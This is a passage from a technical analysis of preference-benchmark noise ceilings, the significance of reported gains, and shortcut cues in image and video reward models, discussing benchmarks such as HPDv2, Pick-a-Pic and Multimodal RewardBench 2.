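| TASTE | 57.6% | 74.1% | 57.6% to 69.5% | about 63% to 69% |
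| HPDv2, four best generators | 65.1% | 79.0% | 65.1% to 77.5% | about 70% to 76% |

In both datasets, the winner's average share of the votes is higher than the highest possible ceiling. The last column is approximate, since sampling error could move the lower end for TASTE by two or three points. It still rules out the possibility that HPDv2's close comparisons are a mixture of certainties and coin flips, because the ceiling would then be 65%.

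Zhu and colleagues propose a second ceiling of 76.7% for predicting the majority vote of five designers. They assume that a perfect predictor gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs. Both assumptions are doubtful. If designers in general are evenly split on a pair, five of them will still vote 4–1 31% of the time, and nobody can predict which design wins those votes. The winner of a 3–2 vote is also more likely than not to be the more popular design among designers in general, so a good predictor should get more than half of those pairs right. Agreement of 57.6% allows a ceiling of up to 83% for predicting the majority, so accuracy above 78% wouldn't by itself prove that something had gone wrong, although Zhu and colleagues suggest it would.

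Another common method is to split the voters into halves and measure how often the halves agree. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *UrbanAlign* for comparisons of street photographs, including which street looked safer. The halves agreed on 78% to 87% of pairs, depending on the question. On safety, the halves agreed on 81.8% of pairs and the model was right on 81.6%, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model matches the ceiling.

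The rate at which two halves agree is only the lower end of the range for the ceiling, C. The bounds on C hold for any two independent labels from the same process, whether each is one person's choice or a group's majority vote. If each half was a single person, which is possible because some pairs may have had only two votes, the ceiling for safety could be as high as 89.9%. The model's accuracy also has a margin of 5 to 10 points, which makes a close match less impressive.

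All of these methods fail if the votes and the benchmark's labels come from different processes. Ushio and colleagues describe a set of small photographs whose original labels effectively came from people who saw them at full size. Other researchers later asked about 50 people to label each shrunken version. These people were less certain, so the estimated Bayes error, which should be the lowest error possible, was higher than the actual error of a good classifier. Pick-a-Pic poses a similar problem, because disagreement among outsiders wouldn't show how predictable its users' own choices are.

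Even with the right people, estimates of the ceiling can vary widely when each item has only a few votes. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) used online comments, each labeled for emotion by an average of about 3.4 people, to compare methods of estimating the ceiling. With seven emotion categories, the estimated ceiling ranged from 61% to 74%. Depending on the method, the estimates implied that between 38% and 103% of a classifier's errors were unavoidable. For this dataset, Inoshita firmly concludes only that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

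Inoshita also used one group of annotators to estimate the ceiling and another to score the classifier, so that the same random votes wouldn't affect both figures. This precaution matters even more when developers have used the votes to decide which pairs to keep.

### How consensus filtering hides disagreement

Suppose everyone agrees on half of the pairs in a dataset and the other half are coin flips. Agreement and the ceiling are both 75%. If the developers ask three people to judge each pair and keep only the pairs on which all three agree, they keep all the certain pairs and a quarter of the coin flips, because three coins land the same way a quarter of the time. Of every 1,000 original pairs, 500 certain pairs and 125 coin flips remain.

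Agreement among the three annotators is now 100%, because the developers removed every pair without a unanimous vote. But a fifth of the remaining labels are still coin flips, and the best possible predictor gets only half of those right, so the true ceiling is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. A new annotator would also match the labels 90% of the time. Requiring five unanimous votes instead of three would raise the ceiling to 97.1%, while measured agreement would stay at 100%.

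The effect of filtering depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. In both extreme datasets with 65% agreement, requiring three unanimous votes keeps 47.5% of the pairs. The ceiling after filtering is 81.6% if the original pairs were a mixture of certainties and coin flips, and 97.6% if they were all equally contested. It is higher in the second case because three people who agree almost always prefer the more popular item, though a new person would match those labels 76% of the time. Measured agreement and the share of pairs kept are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to distinguish them.

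The designers' votes in TASTE show the problem in real data. When three of the five designers agreed on a pair, another designer agreed with them only 67% of the time, and when four agreed, the fifth joined them 71% of the time. If Zhu and colleagues had kept only the pairs on which four designers agreed, they could have reported perfect agreement on labels that the next designer would reject 29% of the time. They did not filter their dataset this way.

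The agreement of about 95% in Multimodal RewardBench 2 also comes from the votes that decided which pairs to keep, so the benchmark's real ceiling could be close to that figure or well below it. Its developers could find out by having new annotators judge a random sample of the pairs they kept. The rate at which two new annotators agree would be a sound starting point for the bounds.

### From correlations to choices

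Laboratory studies usually report correlations between people's ratings. The arcsine formula for converting them into agreement on pairs assumes that each person prefers whichever item they would rate higher, and that ratings follow a normal distribution. To see where the formula comes from, picture each pair of items as a point whose position depends on how much each of two people prefers one item to the other. After rescaling, the points form a round cloud. Each person's choice depends on which side of a line through the center a point falls, and the two people's lines cross at an angle of arccos(r), where r is the correlation between their ratings. They disagree when a point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines. The wedges contain arccos(r)/π of the points, so

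A = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The best predictor knows each item's average rating in the whole population, which correlates with one person's ratings at √r. The ceiling for that person's choices is therefore

C = 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π

| Correlation between two people | Agreement | Ceiling for one label | Highest ceiling that this agreement allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 53.2% | 60.2% | 62.6% |
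| 0.20 | 56.4% | 64.8% | 67.9% |
| 0.40 | 63.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.80 | 79.5% | 85.2% | 88.4% |

The correlation between two people's judgments was 0.40 for the varied photographs that Brielmann and Pelli studied. At that correlation, two people would agree on about 63% of random pairs, and a perfect model of shared taste would predict one person's choice about 72% of the time.

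The assumption of normality matters most if ratings cluster. If a set contained only very beautiful and very ugly pictures, most random pairs would be obvious or nearly tied, and agreement could differ from the figures in the table. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, doesn't require this assumption. It is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, agreement is therefore exactly (1 + τ)/2, so the τ of 0.302 for HPDv2's best generators gives 65.1%.

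A benchmark's pairs also aren't drawn at random from a varied collection. If pictures varied half as much in shared appeal as Brielmann and Pelli's photographs did, with private taste and error unchanged, the correlation would fall from 0.40 to 0.14. Agreement would then be about 55% and the ceiling about 62%. So correlations from laboratory studies of varied pictures probably give ceilings that are too high for outputs from two good generators.

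When a benchmark uses average ratings instead of choices, researchers usually estimate the ceiling as Parkinson and colleagues did for street photographs. They correlate the average ratings from two halves of the raters, apply the Spearman-Brown formula and take the square root. This assumes that the halves differ only by chance. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which tests how well models predict viewers' emotions, treats the correlation between halves itself as the ceiling. It reports 0.69 for how stirred up one set of images made people feel. If this is the uncorrected correlation, the full group's average has a reliability of 0.82 and the ceiling is 0.90. The best model reached only 56% to 68% of the published ceilings for this emotion, and it would fall further short of the correct ones.

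*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained ten variants of each model to predict people's ratings of how authentic images looked. Because the variants' predictions differed somewhat, it multiplies the reliability of the human ratings by the average correlation between variants before taking the square root. With a human reliability of 0.81 and a correlation of 0.80 between variants, the limit falls from 0.90 to 0.80. This lower figure is useful for judging one kind of model, but it isn't a noise ceiling, because a model whose variants agree more closely could exceed it.

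### A higher ceiling for a model of one person

The same formulas apply to a single person. Here m is the probability that someone picks the option they choose more often, and S is how often they repeat a choice when they see the same pair again. The ceiling for a model of that person lies between S and (1 + √(2S − 1))/2. The 68% repeat rate for comparisons of AI answers gives a ceiling between 68% and 80%.

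People agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with others, if their repeated choices are independent and come from the same population. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the difference measures stable private taste exactly. They score a choice of one item as +1 and of the other as −1, and work out each person's average over endless repetitions. If τ is now the variance of these averages between people, then

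S − A = τ/2

On a pair that divides people 50–50, A is 50%. S is 100% and τ is 1 if everyone has a firm preference, but S is 50% and τ is 0 if everyone chooses at random. No analysis can distinguish these two cases from one forced choice per person. Adding a tie option shows only how many people have no preference.

Measuring τ for one pair takes many repeated judgments. According to the guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove, about 15,000 people judging the same pair twice are enough to tell with 95% confidence whether τ is above or below a threshold 0.1 away. Fewer would often be enough, since this is a worst-case guarantee. The average over a whole benchmark is much easier to measure. Five hundred repeated choices, spread over many pairs and people, would give S to within about 2 points.

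The noise ceiling can be much higher for a model of one person's taste than for a model of shared taste. In the Vienna study of abstract paintings, two people's ratings correlated at about 0.20, and one person's ratings a week apart correlated at 0.71. For random pairs of paintings, the arcsine formula converts these correlations to ceilings of 65% for a model of shared taste and 82% for a model of one person. For Brielmann and Pelli's photographs, the ceilings are about 72% and 89%, although memory of the earlier ratings probably raised the second figure.

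A reward model can benefit from the higher ceiling only if its input identifies the annotator and it has learned that person's taste. A model that gives each image a single score for everyone is still limited by C, however consistent each annotator is.

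## Whether reported gains fit under the ceiling

A reward model that scores 75% may be close to the highest possible score on one benchmark and more than 20 points below it on another. Each score therefore has to be compared with the ceiling of its own benchmark, and for most benchmarks the evidence supports only a range for that ceiling.

### Scores beside ceilings

Ma and colleagues compared their reward model, HPSv3, with seven others on four sets of image pairs. The seven include three models that their developers trained on their own data: ImageReward, PickScore (on Pick-a-Pic) and HPSv2 (on HPDv2). MPS (2024) was trained on another large set of human choices. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes a newer reward model and a new set of 212,000 preference pairs.

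Other recent results come from general vision-language models such as Google's Gemini. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave these models a rubric (a written list of criteria) before asking them to compare two images. Vision-language models had written the rubrics from as few as 100 labeled pairs. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) tests models on 2,251 pairs of edited images. For video, *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports the accuracy of the VideoReward model on existing benchmarks.

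| Benchmark | Reported accuracy | Probable ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | ImageReward 65.1%, HPSv2 65.7%, HPSv3 66.8%, MPS 67.5% | 65% to 78% |
| Pick-a-Pic | PickScore 70.5%, HPSv3 72.8% | Unknown |
| HPDv2 | HPSv2 83.3%, MPS 83.5%, HPSv3 85.4% | 78% to 88% for one labeler's choices, possibly near 100% for the average of ten |
| HPDv3 | HPSv3 76.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a rubric 78.3%, HPSv3++ 86.7% | About 98% |
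| Multimodal RewardBench 2, image generation | Gemini 3 Pro 74.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a rubric 78.9% | About 82% to 98% |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing | Gemini 3 Pro 74.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a rubric 79.2% | About 82% to 98% |
| EditReward-Compass | Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.3% | About 97% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | VideoReward 73.2% | At least 77% |
| GenAI-Bench, video | VideoReward 69.9% | At least 74% |

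Only the ranges for ImageReward and HPDv2 are based on measured agreement. ImageReward's range widens to 60–82% after accounting for its small sample.

The other ranges for images depend on assumptions about the pairs before filtering. For HPDv3 and EditReward-Compass, the ranges in the table are based on the assumption that everyone agreed on half of the original pairs and voted at random on the other half. If HPDv3's test pairs needed eight matching votes out of nine, a pair with random votes would pass only 4% of the time, so few such pairs would remain. The ceiling would fall to about 87% if people had voted at random on nine in ten of the original pairs.

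For Multimodal RewardBench 2, the table assumes that two annotators agreed on 65% of pairs before filtering. Requiring three matching votes would then keep 47.5% of the pairs, close to the half that Hu and colleagues kept, although their rules were slightly less strict. The lower limits for video come from a predictor that never sees the videos. Apart from sampling error, any model's score on labels it hasn't learned from is a lower limit for the ceiling.

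No score in the table is clearly above its ceiling. The closest case is HPDv2, where a labeler matched the average ranking on 85.0% of pairs. If that average included the labeler's own ranking, the ceiling for predicting one labeler is slightly lower, and HPSv3's 85.4% would be just above it. But an average of ten rankings is easier to predict than one person's ranking, so 85.4% would not be surprising if the test uses the average as its label. A score far above a ceiling would suggest that the model had seen the test labels, or that the ceiling was measured with different people.

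HPSv3's 76.9% on HPDv3 is also almost equal to the 76.5% "convergence" that Ma and colleagues report for that dataset. HPSv3++ has since scored ten points higher, so convergence is not the ceiling, and the benchmark could still measure improvement after HPSv3's result in 2025.

### Gains and sampling error

When two models choose different images from a pair, exactly one of them matches the label. Pairs on which the models agree can't affect the difference between their scores. If the models are equally good and disagree on a share D of n pairs, each disagreement works like a coin toss, and the difference in their scores has a standard error of √(D/n). To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a gain must exceed about

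1.96 × √(D/n)

With 1,000 pairs and disagreement on a fifth of them, the threshold is 2.8 percentage points. The table gives the threshold for benchmarks of several sizes.

| Number of pairs | Models disagree on 10% | On 20% | On 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 14,400 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 26,500 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 pairs per task. On its image generation task, the best score rose from 74.4% to 78.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.1% without a rubric, so the newer model accounts for 0.7 points and the rubric for 3.8. The rubric's gain is significant even if the two set-ups disagree on 30% of pairs, but the newer model's gain is not significant at any level of disagreement in the table. On the editing task, the rubric added 1.8 points, which is too little to be significant with 1,000 pairs,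 but its 1.7-point gain on HPDv3 is significant because that test set has 14,400 pairs.

*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to write a new rubric for every prompt and then score both images against it. The paper reports that this model beats the best earlier reward model by 2.8 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2, 0.72 on GenAI-Bench and 0.25 on a cleaned version of GenAI-Bench. The gain on Multimodal RewardBench 2 is borderline. GenAI-Bench has about 1,700 image pairs before ties are removed, so the threshold there is at least 2.1 points if the models disagree on a fifth of pairs. The other two gains are far below that threshold.

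Kan and colleagues trained in two stages, and the second stage, reinforcement learning, raised accuracy in all 12 of their comparisons, by between 0.2 and 2.2 points. Most of these gains are too small to be convincing alone, but together they are stronger evidence. If the second stage made no difference, all 12 comparisons would show gains about once in 4,096 attempts. This calculation overstates the evidence because some of the benchmarks overlap, but a small real improvement is the most likely explanation.

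Another benchmark has only 170 items, so each item is worth 0.59 points. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to judge text answers about images, and one version trailed the leader on this benchmark by "only 0.58%", a difference of one answer. They also report a relative improvement of 8.9% over an earlier model on the first Multimodal RewardBench. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 79.3%, or 6.5 points, and GPT-5.2 had already scored 75.3%.

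The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. In ImageReward and HPDv2, one person's ranking of images for a prompt produces many pairs, so an unusual prompt or annotator affects all of them. ImageReward's test set has 466 prompts, which would yield about 7,000 pairs at the rate in its training data. If the models disagree on a fifth of pairs, the threshold is 1.0 point when the pairs are independent and 4.1 points when each prompt counts as one observation. The improvement from 65.1% to 67.5% is 2.4 points, which lies between these thresholds. HPDv2's improvement of 2.1 points is just as uncertain, since its 15,300 pairs come from 400 groups of images. Researchers who have the individual answers could settle both cases by resampling whole prompts instead of pairs.

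Tian and colleagues give margins of 0.1 to 0.4 points, which are standard deviations across three runs on the same pairs. These margins measure how much a model's answers vary when it repeats the test. They don't measure how much the score would change with new pairs.

### Why judging each pair twice doesn't double the sample

Hu and colleagues had each model judge every pair twice, with the outputs in both orders. They count the two judgments as independent data and say the larger sample improves the statistics. But both judgments compare the same two outputs and are scored against the same human label. If the annotators made a mistake, a model that judges the pair correctly in both orders loses credit twice.

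Let ρ be the correlation between being right in one order and being right in the other. Averaging the two results for each of n pairs is then worth as much as

2n / (1 + ρ)

independent judgments. If a model always makes the same choice in both orders, ρ is 1 and the sample is still n. This is always so for models such as HPSv3 that score each image separately, because the order can't affect their scores. Treating 1,000 pairs as 2,000 would lower the threshold for a significant gain from 2.8 points to 2.0, and a gain of 2.3 points would pass when it should not.

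A model that always picks the first output is right in exactly one of the two orders for every pair, so ρ in the formula is −1 and the model scores exactly 50% on any benchmark. This score has no sampling error, even though it doesn't depend on the content of the outputs. Judging in both orders is worthwhile because it prevents such a bias from raising a model's score, but it provides almost no new information about a model without the bias.

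### Random noise makes gains smaller

Suppose that a model picks the truly preferred image in a share a of pairs, and that a share e of the labels are wrong at random. The model gets credit when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

For two models, the e at the front cancels when one subtracts their scores, which leaves

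observed gain = (1 − 2e) × true gain

If a random fifth of the labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 80% and 86% will score 68.0% and 71.6%, so the true gain of 6 points shrinks to 3.6. If the models are equally accurate, the expected gain is zero even with these errors. Random label errors therefore shrink real gains and produce false ones only by chance, which a significance test accounts for.

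Wrong labels shrink the measured gain of one model over another but don't change how often the two models disagree, so the threshold for significance stays the same. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, a benchmark needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs to detect the gain as easily as it would with correct labels. When a fifth are wrong, it needs 2.8 times as many.

Some labels are noisier than others. The shrinkage depends on the error rate among pairs on which the models disagree, and annotators are probably more evenly split on those pairs than on the average pair. If ImageReward's annotators split 77.4% to 22.6% on every pair, the shrinkage factor would be 0.55, and ImageReward's improvement of 2.4 points would correspond to a true gain of about 4.4 points in predicting what most people prefer. If the models disagree mainly on pairs where annotators are almost evenly split, the shrinkage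 is much stronger.

Kan and colleagues provide a partial test. They noticed that some GenAI-Bench pairs had mismatched images or wrong labels, so they asked three experts to relabel the pairs and kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label. All 16 models they tested scored higher on the cleaned set, 15 of them by 7 to 11 points. The gap between Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 12.4 points to 15.1.

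The formula predicts this direction, and the ratio of the two gaps would imply that about 9% of the original labels were wrong. That is not a good estimate, because the experts' disagreements also led to the removal of pairs that were merely close.

UnifiedReward-9B doesn't fit the pattern. It scored 69.2% on the original set, slightly ahead of HPSv2's 68.8%, but only 72.8% on the cleaned set, where HPSv2 scored 78.1%. It must therefore have agreed more often than HPSv2 with the labels that the experts didn't confirm. It may have learned some of the same mistakes that the labels contain, although chance or an error in the published figures could also explain the result.

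### Whether the remaining headroom is real

On ImageReward, the best model may have about 10 points left to gain, or none. HPSv3, from 2025, scores only 1.7 points higher than the 2023 model. We would expect such slow progress near a ceiling. But the newer models learned mainly from the choices of people other than ImageReward's annotators, so they might also have stalled because those annotators had different tastes or instructions.

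HPDv3 clearly had room above HPSv3's 76.9%. HPSv3++ reached 86.7%, and Tian and colleagues report an average of 90.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro when its rubric instructions included examples of human preferences from the benchmark's training data. Without those examples, it scored 78.3% with the rubric. Most of its errors without the examples therefore can't have been due to unpredictable labels. The examples may have taught the model what these annotators value, or they may have shown it which kinds of image tend to win in this dataset.

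The headroom on EditReward-Compass also looks real, though its size is uncertain. Three annotators selected candidate pairs, and a pair was kept only if five others agreed unanimously. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 74.3% is far below the ceiling that such a filter should produce. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 36.2%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark apparently counts equal scores for two images as a wrong answer. Some of the 26% of pairs that Gemini missed may therefore be ties rather than wrong choices, and a model could improve its result by using more finely graded scores.

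On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the best score for image generation is 3 to 19 points below the ceiling, under the assumption in the table. Hu and colleagues had already removed the pairs that were easy for models, so the models' errors on this benchmark are weak evidence of how often they would fail on ordinary pairs.

Hu and colleagues also had each model judge every pair up to nine times and took its majority answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 71.3% to 72.5% on 1,200 pairs, and other models gained less or nothing. Even the largest gain is below the 1.8-point threshold that applies if the single answer and the majority differ on a tenth of pairs. Most of the models' errors are therefore consistent, so repeated judging can't remove them.

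### Cues that models and labels share

A model can score well on a benchmark without judging the outputs. On VideoGen-RewardBench, which pairs videos from 12 generators, Kling 1.5 won 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 won 16.8%. *IsoVRBench* therefore tests a predictor that is given only the names of the two generators that made the videos. It trains the predictor on four fifths of the labels and tests it on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until every label has been predicted.

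| Benchmark | Generator names only | VideoReward | LiFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 77.4% | 73.2% | 56.8% |
| GenAI-Bench | 74.1% | 69.9% | 50.7% |

VideoReward and LiFT, another video reward model, scored lower than a predictor that had seen no videos. VideoGen-RewardBench has over 26,500 pairs according to *RewardVerse* (2026), so sampling error can't explain the result there. A reward model could gain several points on that benchmark by learning to recognize each generator's style. *IsoVRBench* reports that VideoReward relies on the generator's identity on another benchmark, VBench-2.0.

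If better generators usually make better videos, a reward model can reasonably use the generator's identity to judge which video is better. But a model that relies on this would be of little use for training a generator, where it has to choose between outputs from the same system. Comparing the model's score with a noise ceiling doesn't reveal this problem. Habits that annotators share, such as preferring brighter images, make their labels more predictable, so they raise the ceiling along with the score.

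This cue is absent from pairs from a single generator, which make up 57.4% of Multimodal RewardBench 2. On image generation, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 70.4% of these pairs and 79.7% of the others, a gap of more than three standard errors. The gap does not prove that Gemini recognizes generators, because outputs from one generator are probably closer in quality, which would also lower accuracy. A gain that appeared only on pairs from different generators would still be suspect.

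Position can be another shared cue. Tian and colleagues tested models on HPDv3 with the images in their original order and again with them swapped. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 91.7% to 61.5% after the swap. The original order must usually put the preferred image on the side that the model favors, because favoring one side wouldn't produce such a gap if each side held the preferred image equally often. Testing only the original order would give 91.7% instead of the 76.6% average across both orders.

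Zhang and colleagues found this flaw in the published evaluation of R1-Reward, a rival model. The evaluation always put the preferred answer first. When they tested the released model on the VL-RewardBench benchmark, it scored 50.8%. Part of that low score came from a different fault, since the model often repeated itself until no answer could be extracted.

A model can also be misled by a cue that didn't sway the annotators. In the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, GPT-5 was right in 88.2% of pairs where annotators preferred an answer with images to one without, but in only 38.9% of pairs where they preferred the answer without images. A different mix of these pairs would change GPT-5's score even if its ability stayed the same.

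### Training data from the same source

If test pairs appear in the training data, a model can memorize their labels. Zhang and colleagues removed overlapping items before training, but outsiders can't check every rival model's training data for overlap. Zhang and colleagues note that part of the training data for BaseReward, the previous leader, is unavailable, and that the model's published scores on parts of one benchmark are inconsistent with its overall score.

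Removing duplicates still leaves similarities between training and test data. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on 50,000 pairs from the MM-RLHF dataset and another on 50,000 pairs of their own.

| Training data | MM-RLHF's own benchmark | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 94.7% | 51.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues' pairs | 77.1% | 75.9% |

The first model would look excellent on one benchmark and no better than guessing on the other. It had evidently learned something specific to MM-RLHF, either the annotators' standards or the style of the preferred answers.

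Image reward models show milder versions of this. HPSv3 scored 76.9% on HPDv3, which also supplied its training data, but 60.2% on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Hu and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on older generators' images do worse on images from newer ones. The tests of Kan and colleagues' models also aren't fully separate from their training, because the models were trained partly on EvalMuse-40K, and EvalMuse is one of the five sources of image prompts for Multimodal RewardBench 2. Hu and colleagues used only the test portions of their sources, so the benchmark shouldn't repeat prompts from the training data, but it probably contains similar ones.

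A gain from such similarity is a real improvement in predicting those annotators' choices, but it is misleading to present it as an improvement in predicting what people in general prefer.

### Choosing among runs and prompts

When developers test many versions of a model and report the best score, that score is partly luck. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and any two disagree on 200 of 1,000 pairs. The best will beat their average by chance, by about 1.9 points on average, or 1.5 points with ten versions.

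Choosing a version on separate data avoids this. Kirstain and colleagues picked the final version of PickScore by its accuracy on a validation set. Tian and colleagues reported their main results with five candidate rubrics per training pair, even though using 20 raised one model's score from 70.2% to 74.4%, so they evidently didn't just report the best setting they had tried.

Prompts for vision-language models offer even more room for selection. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* reports that changing only the instructions raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 34.2% to 46.8% on the same pairs. Differences in instructions and settings probably also explain why three papers report different scores for this model on Multimodal RewardBench 2.

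| Who tested Qwen3-VL-8B | Image generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | 59.4% | 61.7% |
| Kan and colleagues | 61.2% | 63.4% |

The scores differ by 3.6 points for generation and 4.2 for editing, more than many of the gains that papers report. Comparing a new model with a score copied from an earlier paper is therefore risky, even when the pairs are identical. Kan and colleagues' scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro on these two tasks, 74.4% and 74.9%, are the same as Hu and colleagues' scores for the older Gemini 3 Pro. This may be a coincidence, but Tian and colleagues measured 75.1% and 77.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kan and colleagues' best editing model scored 75.4%, which is above their own editing score for Gemini 3.1 Pro but below Tian and colleagues' score.

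Reported gains can vary even within one team's results. Tian and colleagues found that a rubric raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 76.6% to 78.3% in their main results. In a separate experiment on HPDv3, the score rose from 75.9% to 79.2%, a gain about twice as large.

### PickScore's "superhuman" result

Kirstain and colleagues reported in 2023 that PickScore reached "superhuman performance" at predicting people's preferences. It scored 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic's 500 test pairs, while the friends and colleagues who served as experts scored 68.0%.

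PickScore's lead of 2.5 points over the experts is probably not statistically significant. With 500 pairs, it would be significant only if PickScore and the experts disagreed on fewer than about 8% of them, and two predictors that are each wrong so often are unlikely to agree that much. Kirstain and colleagues give a margin of 0.142 for PickScore, but it covers only the variation between three training runs and leaves out the uncertainty from having only 500 pairs.

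The scoring rule, which gives half points for ties, may also have favored PickScore. The paper's random baseline implies that users call a tie 13.6% of the time. At that rate, if a user is equally likely to choose either image, naming a winner earns 0.50 points on average and calling a tie earns 0.568. Kirstain and colleagues used the validation set to find the tie threshold that gave each model its best score. They let the experts call ties but didn't adjust the experts' answers in this way. If the experts had guessed a winner in a little over a third of the pairs instead of calling a tie, that would have lowered their score by 2.5 percentage points.

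The labels make "superhuman" even harder to interpret. The experts had to guess the prompt writer's choice without knowing what the image was for. PickScore wasn't given that information either, but it was trained on 583,747 choices by 4,375 users of the same website. Kirstain and colleagues kept test prompts out of the training data, but the rule they describe would still have allowed other prompts by the same users. PickScore therefore had much more information than the experts about what users of this website tend to like.

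Kirstain and colleagues use "superhuman performance" to mean outperforming an annotator who doesn't know the user's idea or motivation. That is a much narrower claim than the phrase suggests, and the results on 500 pairs don't firmly establish even that. Outperforming such an annotator would also be unsurprising, since a model can do better than an individual annotator without exceeding the noise ceiling.

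HPSv3 scored 72.8% on the same benchmark two years later, but this result has similar problems. Its lead over PickScore is 2.3 points, below the 3.9-point significance threshold for 500 pairs if the two models disagree on a fifth of them. For PickScore and four other models, Ma and colleagues list exactly the scores that Kirstain and colleagues had published. The comparison is fair only if HPSv3's score was calculated with the same half-point rule and a tie threshold chosen in the same way.

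Nobody knows how far either model is from the ceiling, because the users chose only once. Asking some of them to choose again between the same two images would give an upper limit on any model's accuracy, including one that knew each user's taste.

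## What many judgments together, or a model of one person, can recover

A reward model that can't be expected to score above 70% on single pairs can still be useful. Developers usually want to know which generator is better overall, rather than which of two particular images people prefer. Thousands of the model's judgments together can show this, even though each one is weak evidence.

### Ranking whole generators

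Suppose people prefer generator A's image to generator B's for 55% of prompts. A reward model picks the preferred image 65% of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with which generator made the image. The share of prompts on which it votes for A is

0.65 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.45 = 51.5%

A's margin over an even split has shrunk from 5 points to 1.5. With n prompts, the standard error of A's share is about 50/√n percentage points, which is 5 points for 100 prompts and 0.5 for 10,000. The middle column of the table gives the chance that A comes out ahead. In the last column, the reward model is also slightly biased toward B's style, which moves 2% of the votes from A to B.

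| Prompts | A ranks first, random errors only | A ranks first, slight bias toward B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.1% |

More prompts cancel out random errors, but if the reward model is biased, they make the wrong ranking almost certain.

Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, tested its own reward model in this role in 2026. Arena's leaderboards rank AI models by its website users' votes, which take days to collect. To rank a new model sooner, Arena takes prompts and responses from its website, has the new model respond to the same prompts, and uses the reward model to vote on the responses. Each vote is a probability, so a slight preference counts for less than a clear one. Arena then combines these votes with users' votes on the other models.

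Arena used the reward model, trained on votes cast up to the end of April 2026, to rank models released after that. The rank correlation with the human leaderboard was above 0.98. Across more than 40 models, the method picked the better of two more than 90% of the time when their scores differed by over 10 points, and every time when they differed by over 15. For models within 5 points of each other, even the users' votes were inconclusive.

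On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If Arena's points follow that scale, a 5-point lead means a win rate of only 50.7%. Distinguishing that from an even split would take about 18,600 direct comparisons, so the shortage of human votes is enough to explain this limit.

Leaderboards also mix strong and weak models, which makes a high rank correlation easier to reach, just as wine judges look more reliable when the wines vary widely in quality. Arena uses the method for text, vision, image generation and code, but gives no separate correlation for image generators. It reports that its image reward model, trained on over 3 million pairs, beat HPSv3 and similar models by more than 9 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Since HPSv3 scored 60.2% there, Arena's model probably still gets up to 30% of pairs wrong.

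Testing on newly released generators was a good precaution. A reward model could rank familiar generators by style alone, much as a predictor given only the generators' names did well on video benchmarks. It can't do this as easily for a generator released after its training data ended, although a new version may resemble the old one.

Ma and colleagues make a similar claim for their own model, HPSv3. They compared a human ranking of image generators with the rankings produced by HPSv3 and by older models, including CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a caption and was not trained on preferences.

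| Model | Accuracy on single HPDv3 pairs | Rank correlation across generators |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48.6% | 0.30 |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 0.77 |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 0.81 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3% | 0.87 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 0.94 |

ImageReward is right on little more than half of the single pairs, yet it puts the generators in roughly the right order. The differences in the last column are less certain than they look, because the comparison probably covered only ten generators. Ma and colleagues give Kendall's rank correlation for HPSv3 as 0.8222, which is the value you get when 4 of the 45 pairs among ten generators are reversed. With ten generators, a correlation of 0.94 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.99.

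The generators' average HPSv3 scores also varied widely, from −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 10.55 for Kolors, but the top four all scored at least 10.26. Almost any metric could place Stable Diffusion 2.0 last. Someone choosing a generator would care about the order of the top four, and the correlation is only weak evidence that a metric can get that order right.

### Choosing the best of several outputs

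Developers also use reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a generator makes N outputs for a prompt and they keep the one with the highest score. If scores and true quality are normally distributed and correlate at r, the expected gain in quality over a random output is

gain = r × m(N) standard deviations

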